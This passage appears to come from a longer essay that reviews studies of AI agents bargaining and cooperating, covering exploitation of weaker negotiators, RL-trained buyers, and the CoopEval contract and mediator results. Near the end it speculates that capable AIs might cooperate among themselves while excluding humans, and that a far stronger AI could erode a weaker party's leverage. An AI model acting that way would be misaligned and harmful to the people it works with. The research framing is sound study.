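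An April 2026 thesis, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, describes how to measure exploitation by comparing what the stronger agent gets with a fair outcome. For dividing items and negotiating accords, the fair outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. For shared projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, under which those who benefit more from a project pay more towards it.

Total gain and exploitation can rise together, as an invented example shows. Suppose two agents divide a boat, a car and a piano. The stronger agent values them at 60, 30 and 10, the weaker one at 30, 30 and 40, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives the boat to the stronger agent and the rest to the weaker one, for payoffs of 60 and 70. If the stronger agent persuades the weaker one to give up the car too, the payoffs are 90 and 40. The total is still 130, but 30 units have moved from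 the weaker agent to the stronger one. Two poor negotiators might have given the boat to the weaker agent and the rest to the stronger one, for payoffs of 40 and 30, a total of only 70.

The weaker side's payoff rises from 30 to 40 when a shrewd opponent replaces an incompetent one, but falls from 70 to 40 when the shrewd opponent replaces a competent and fair one. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee an improvement for everyone.

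The type of game also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when players differed in capability. In the thesis, however, the signs of exploitation were strongest in dividing items and in diplomatic accords. In the shared-project game, agents had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. Both treaty results could be true if stronger agents take more than a fair share in treaties, but the amount depends little on how much stronger they are. Until that is clear, the treaty results are weak evidence that a well-chosen format protects the weaker side.

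More reasoning did not reliably improve an agent's results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when agents' interests conflicted strongly, gains in capability no longer consistently moved results in one direction. Early results with more than two agents suggest that stronger ones can keep their advantage, and sometimes increase it, by forming coalitions or by steering the group towards an obvious point of agreement. This is evidence against the hope that weaker parties can protect themselves by playing stronger ones off against each other.

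The shift to exploitative play could come from higher capability or from a wider gap, since a higher-rated model is also further ahead of any given opponent. Comparing pairs with the same gap at different ratings would separate the two. If a model rated 1,400 won as much against one rated 1,300 as a model rated 1,200 won against one rated 1,100, the amount won would not depend on level over that range.

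### General ability and bargaining skill

A model's general rank is sometimes a poor predictor of how much it will get from a negotiation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with three tiers of capability from each company. A buyer that knew the likely demand for a product negotiated quantity and price with a seller that did not.

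Capability strongly affected how much value the agents created. The top models captured 98.9 percent of the available value, before counting losses from delay, and the bottom tier captured 91.0 percent. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, bottom-tier models accepted contracts that lost money for one side. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the top.

How the agents divided the gains depended more on which company had made them than on how capable they were. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, so that neither side was more capable, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, kept only 27 percent when selling to the other companies' best models, while Google's best model kept 48 percent in the same role.

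Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually still got more. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and left the seller unchanged, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. They also cite Project Deal, a trial in which AI agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings for them. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because differences in style between companies can easily hide a trend when only three companies are compared but may partly cancel out across more than 30 models.

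The experimenters' prompts gave both agents a number for how patient each side was. Differences in this stated patience explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design produced, and the difference in these agents' ability had much less effect. Bargaining theory predicts that patience will matter, because the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more.

Models with similar benchmark scores can also bargain very differently. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models play buyer and seller against one another, with 20 units of gain to divide in each game. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although general benchmarks rank it close to GPT-4.1. When copies of the same model negotiated with each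 other, the correlation between the opening offer and the final price was about 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

One reason for such results is that a model can understand its opponent without gaining an advantage from that understanding. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, color and warranty. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

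The models' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted and ask for too little in return. A shrewd seller who learned that the buyer cared most about quick delivery would offer it in return for a higher price. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's payoff and lowered the seller's. Requiring agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

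Since the two sides had equal capability, this experiment isolates the effect of information. Better information helps a stronger agent only if the agent acts on it. If it doesn't, the weaker side cannot count on that failure to last, because training can correct it quickly.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from an AI seller. Its reward was the fraction of the possible savings that it captured. For example, if its budget was $50, the seller's cost was $30 and they agreed on $35, the buyer saved $15 of a possible $20 and received a reward of 0.75. It received no reward if it walked away and lost one point if it offered more than its budget.

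Before training, the model opened with offers close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, then for a time made offers so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. Finally, it learned to argue for its low offers and to concede when necessary. By the end, it captured more of the savings as a buyer than models over ten times its size, and it also did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

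A weaker agent can thus overcome a gap in general ability by specializing, much like the network Leela's developers trained for games in which it started without a piece. But the larger models had not had the same training, so this experiment does not show who would win if the stronger agent specialized too.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 144 negotiation sessions between students and AI agents, using cases from a negotiation course at an American business school. GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students, who had just finished a semester of training. In a separate job-offer case, pairs of students scored 0.874 on a normalized measure of joint gain, and pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.960.

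Zhu and colleagues also gave the models extra instructions for tracking the other side's interests and planning ahead. In the job-offer case, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.754 to 0.860, but GPT-5 only from 0.960 to 0.970. Such help narrows the gap when the stronger side is already near the most a deal can yield. This can happen with joint gains, which have a ceiling in any given case, but when the sides compete over shares, they cannot both get their best possible result.

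### What gets selfish models to cooperate

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a negotiation, one player can take advantage of the other without its agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this game and three other social dilemmas, telling each model to maximize its own points. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, but in CoopEval the newer models nearly always defected whether or not they reasoned before answering. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models gained from its cooperation.

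Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation possible between selfish players. In one, players repeated the game with the same partner. In another, they changed partners every round but saw each new partner's record. In a third, a mediator played for anyone who handed over the decision. Such a mediator can cooperate for both players if both hand over the decision, and defect for a player who does so alone.

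Players could also agree on a contract. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of nothing. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

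In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Records of partners and their earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Records of partners only | 0.32 | – |
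| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller records can all sustain complete cooperation, so the large differences come from how the models handled them. The result for records is discouraging for vertical reciprocity because its rule of good standing depends on the fuller history. When Tewolde and colleagues supplied that history, the models cooperated less than they did with the simpler record. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Written rules produced much more cooperation in Glass's tournament, but a judge applied them, while the models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment had to work out the rules during play.

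Contracts and mediators increased total welfare but did not divide it evenly. With contracts, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have earned if everyone had cooperated. GPT-4o averaged 0.45, up from −0.13 without any arrangement. Too much generosity, as well as weakness, could lower a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 with contracts and was sometimes too generous, according to Tewolde and colleagues.

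Cooperation rose to the near-perfect scores in the last column partly because models that played badly, such as GPT-4o, became rare, so the scores are also less reassuring for weak players than they look. The remaining models cooperated with one another, as AIs might do if they excluded humans from their legal order.

### From narrow gaps to wide ones

The ability gaps in these experiments are small compared with the one people might face with an ASI. Gill and Prowse's high and low scorers differed by about a third of a step in their reasoning, and CoopEval's oldest model dates from May 2024, less than two years before the study. Trends measured over such small gaps cannot continue unchanged indefinitely. Suppose a lead of 100 rating points moved the split of a surplus from 50–50 to 55–45. If every further 100 points had the same effect, the stronger side would get everything at a lead of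 1,000 points, and more than everything beyond that. The trend must therefore change at some point, which we cannot identify from data on narrow gaps.

In the bargaining games, a negotiator can refuse any deal, so even the most capable opponent has to offer slightly more than the other side would get without one. This protects a weaker negotiator only if it can tell a good deal from a bad one. Models in Liang and Xu's bottom tier often could not, while those in the middle tier almost always could. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects any contract that would lose money.

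To check a contract, the weaker negotiator only needs to be able to add up its value, however capable the other side is. This works for a contract that consists of one quantity and one payment. But a much stronger negotiator could propose terms whose consequences the weaker side cannot calculate. The safest reply would then be to refuse everything too complicated to check, even if that meant losing some good deals.

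The experimenters also guarantee that contracts bind both sides and that neither side can seize the goods or harm the other for refusing. The experiments vary the players' reasoning but protect the weaker side's leverage, so they cannot test Mohseni's claim that this leverage will run out. Repeated games come somewhat closer because they need no outside enforcement, but they still give both players the same power to retaliate. None of these studies let the stronger player spend some of its winnings on weakening the other's retaliation or worsening what the other gets by refusing, as an experiment closer to the wide gap would.
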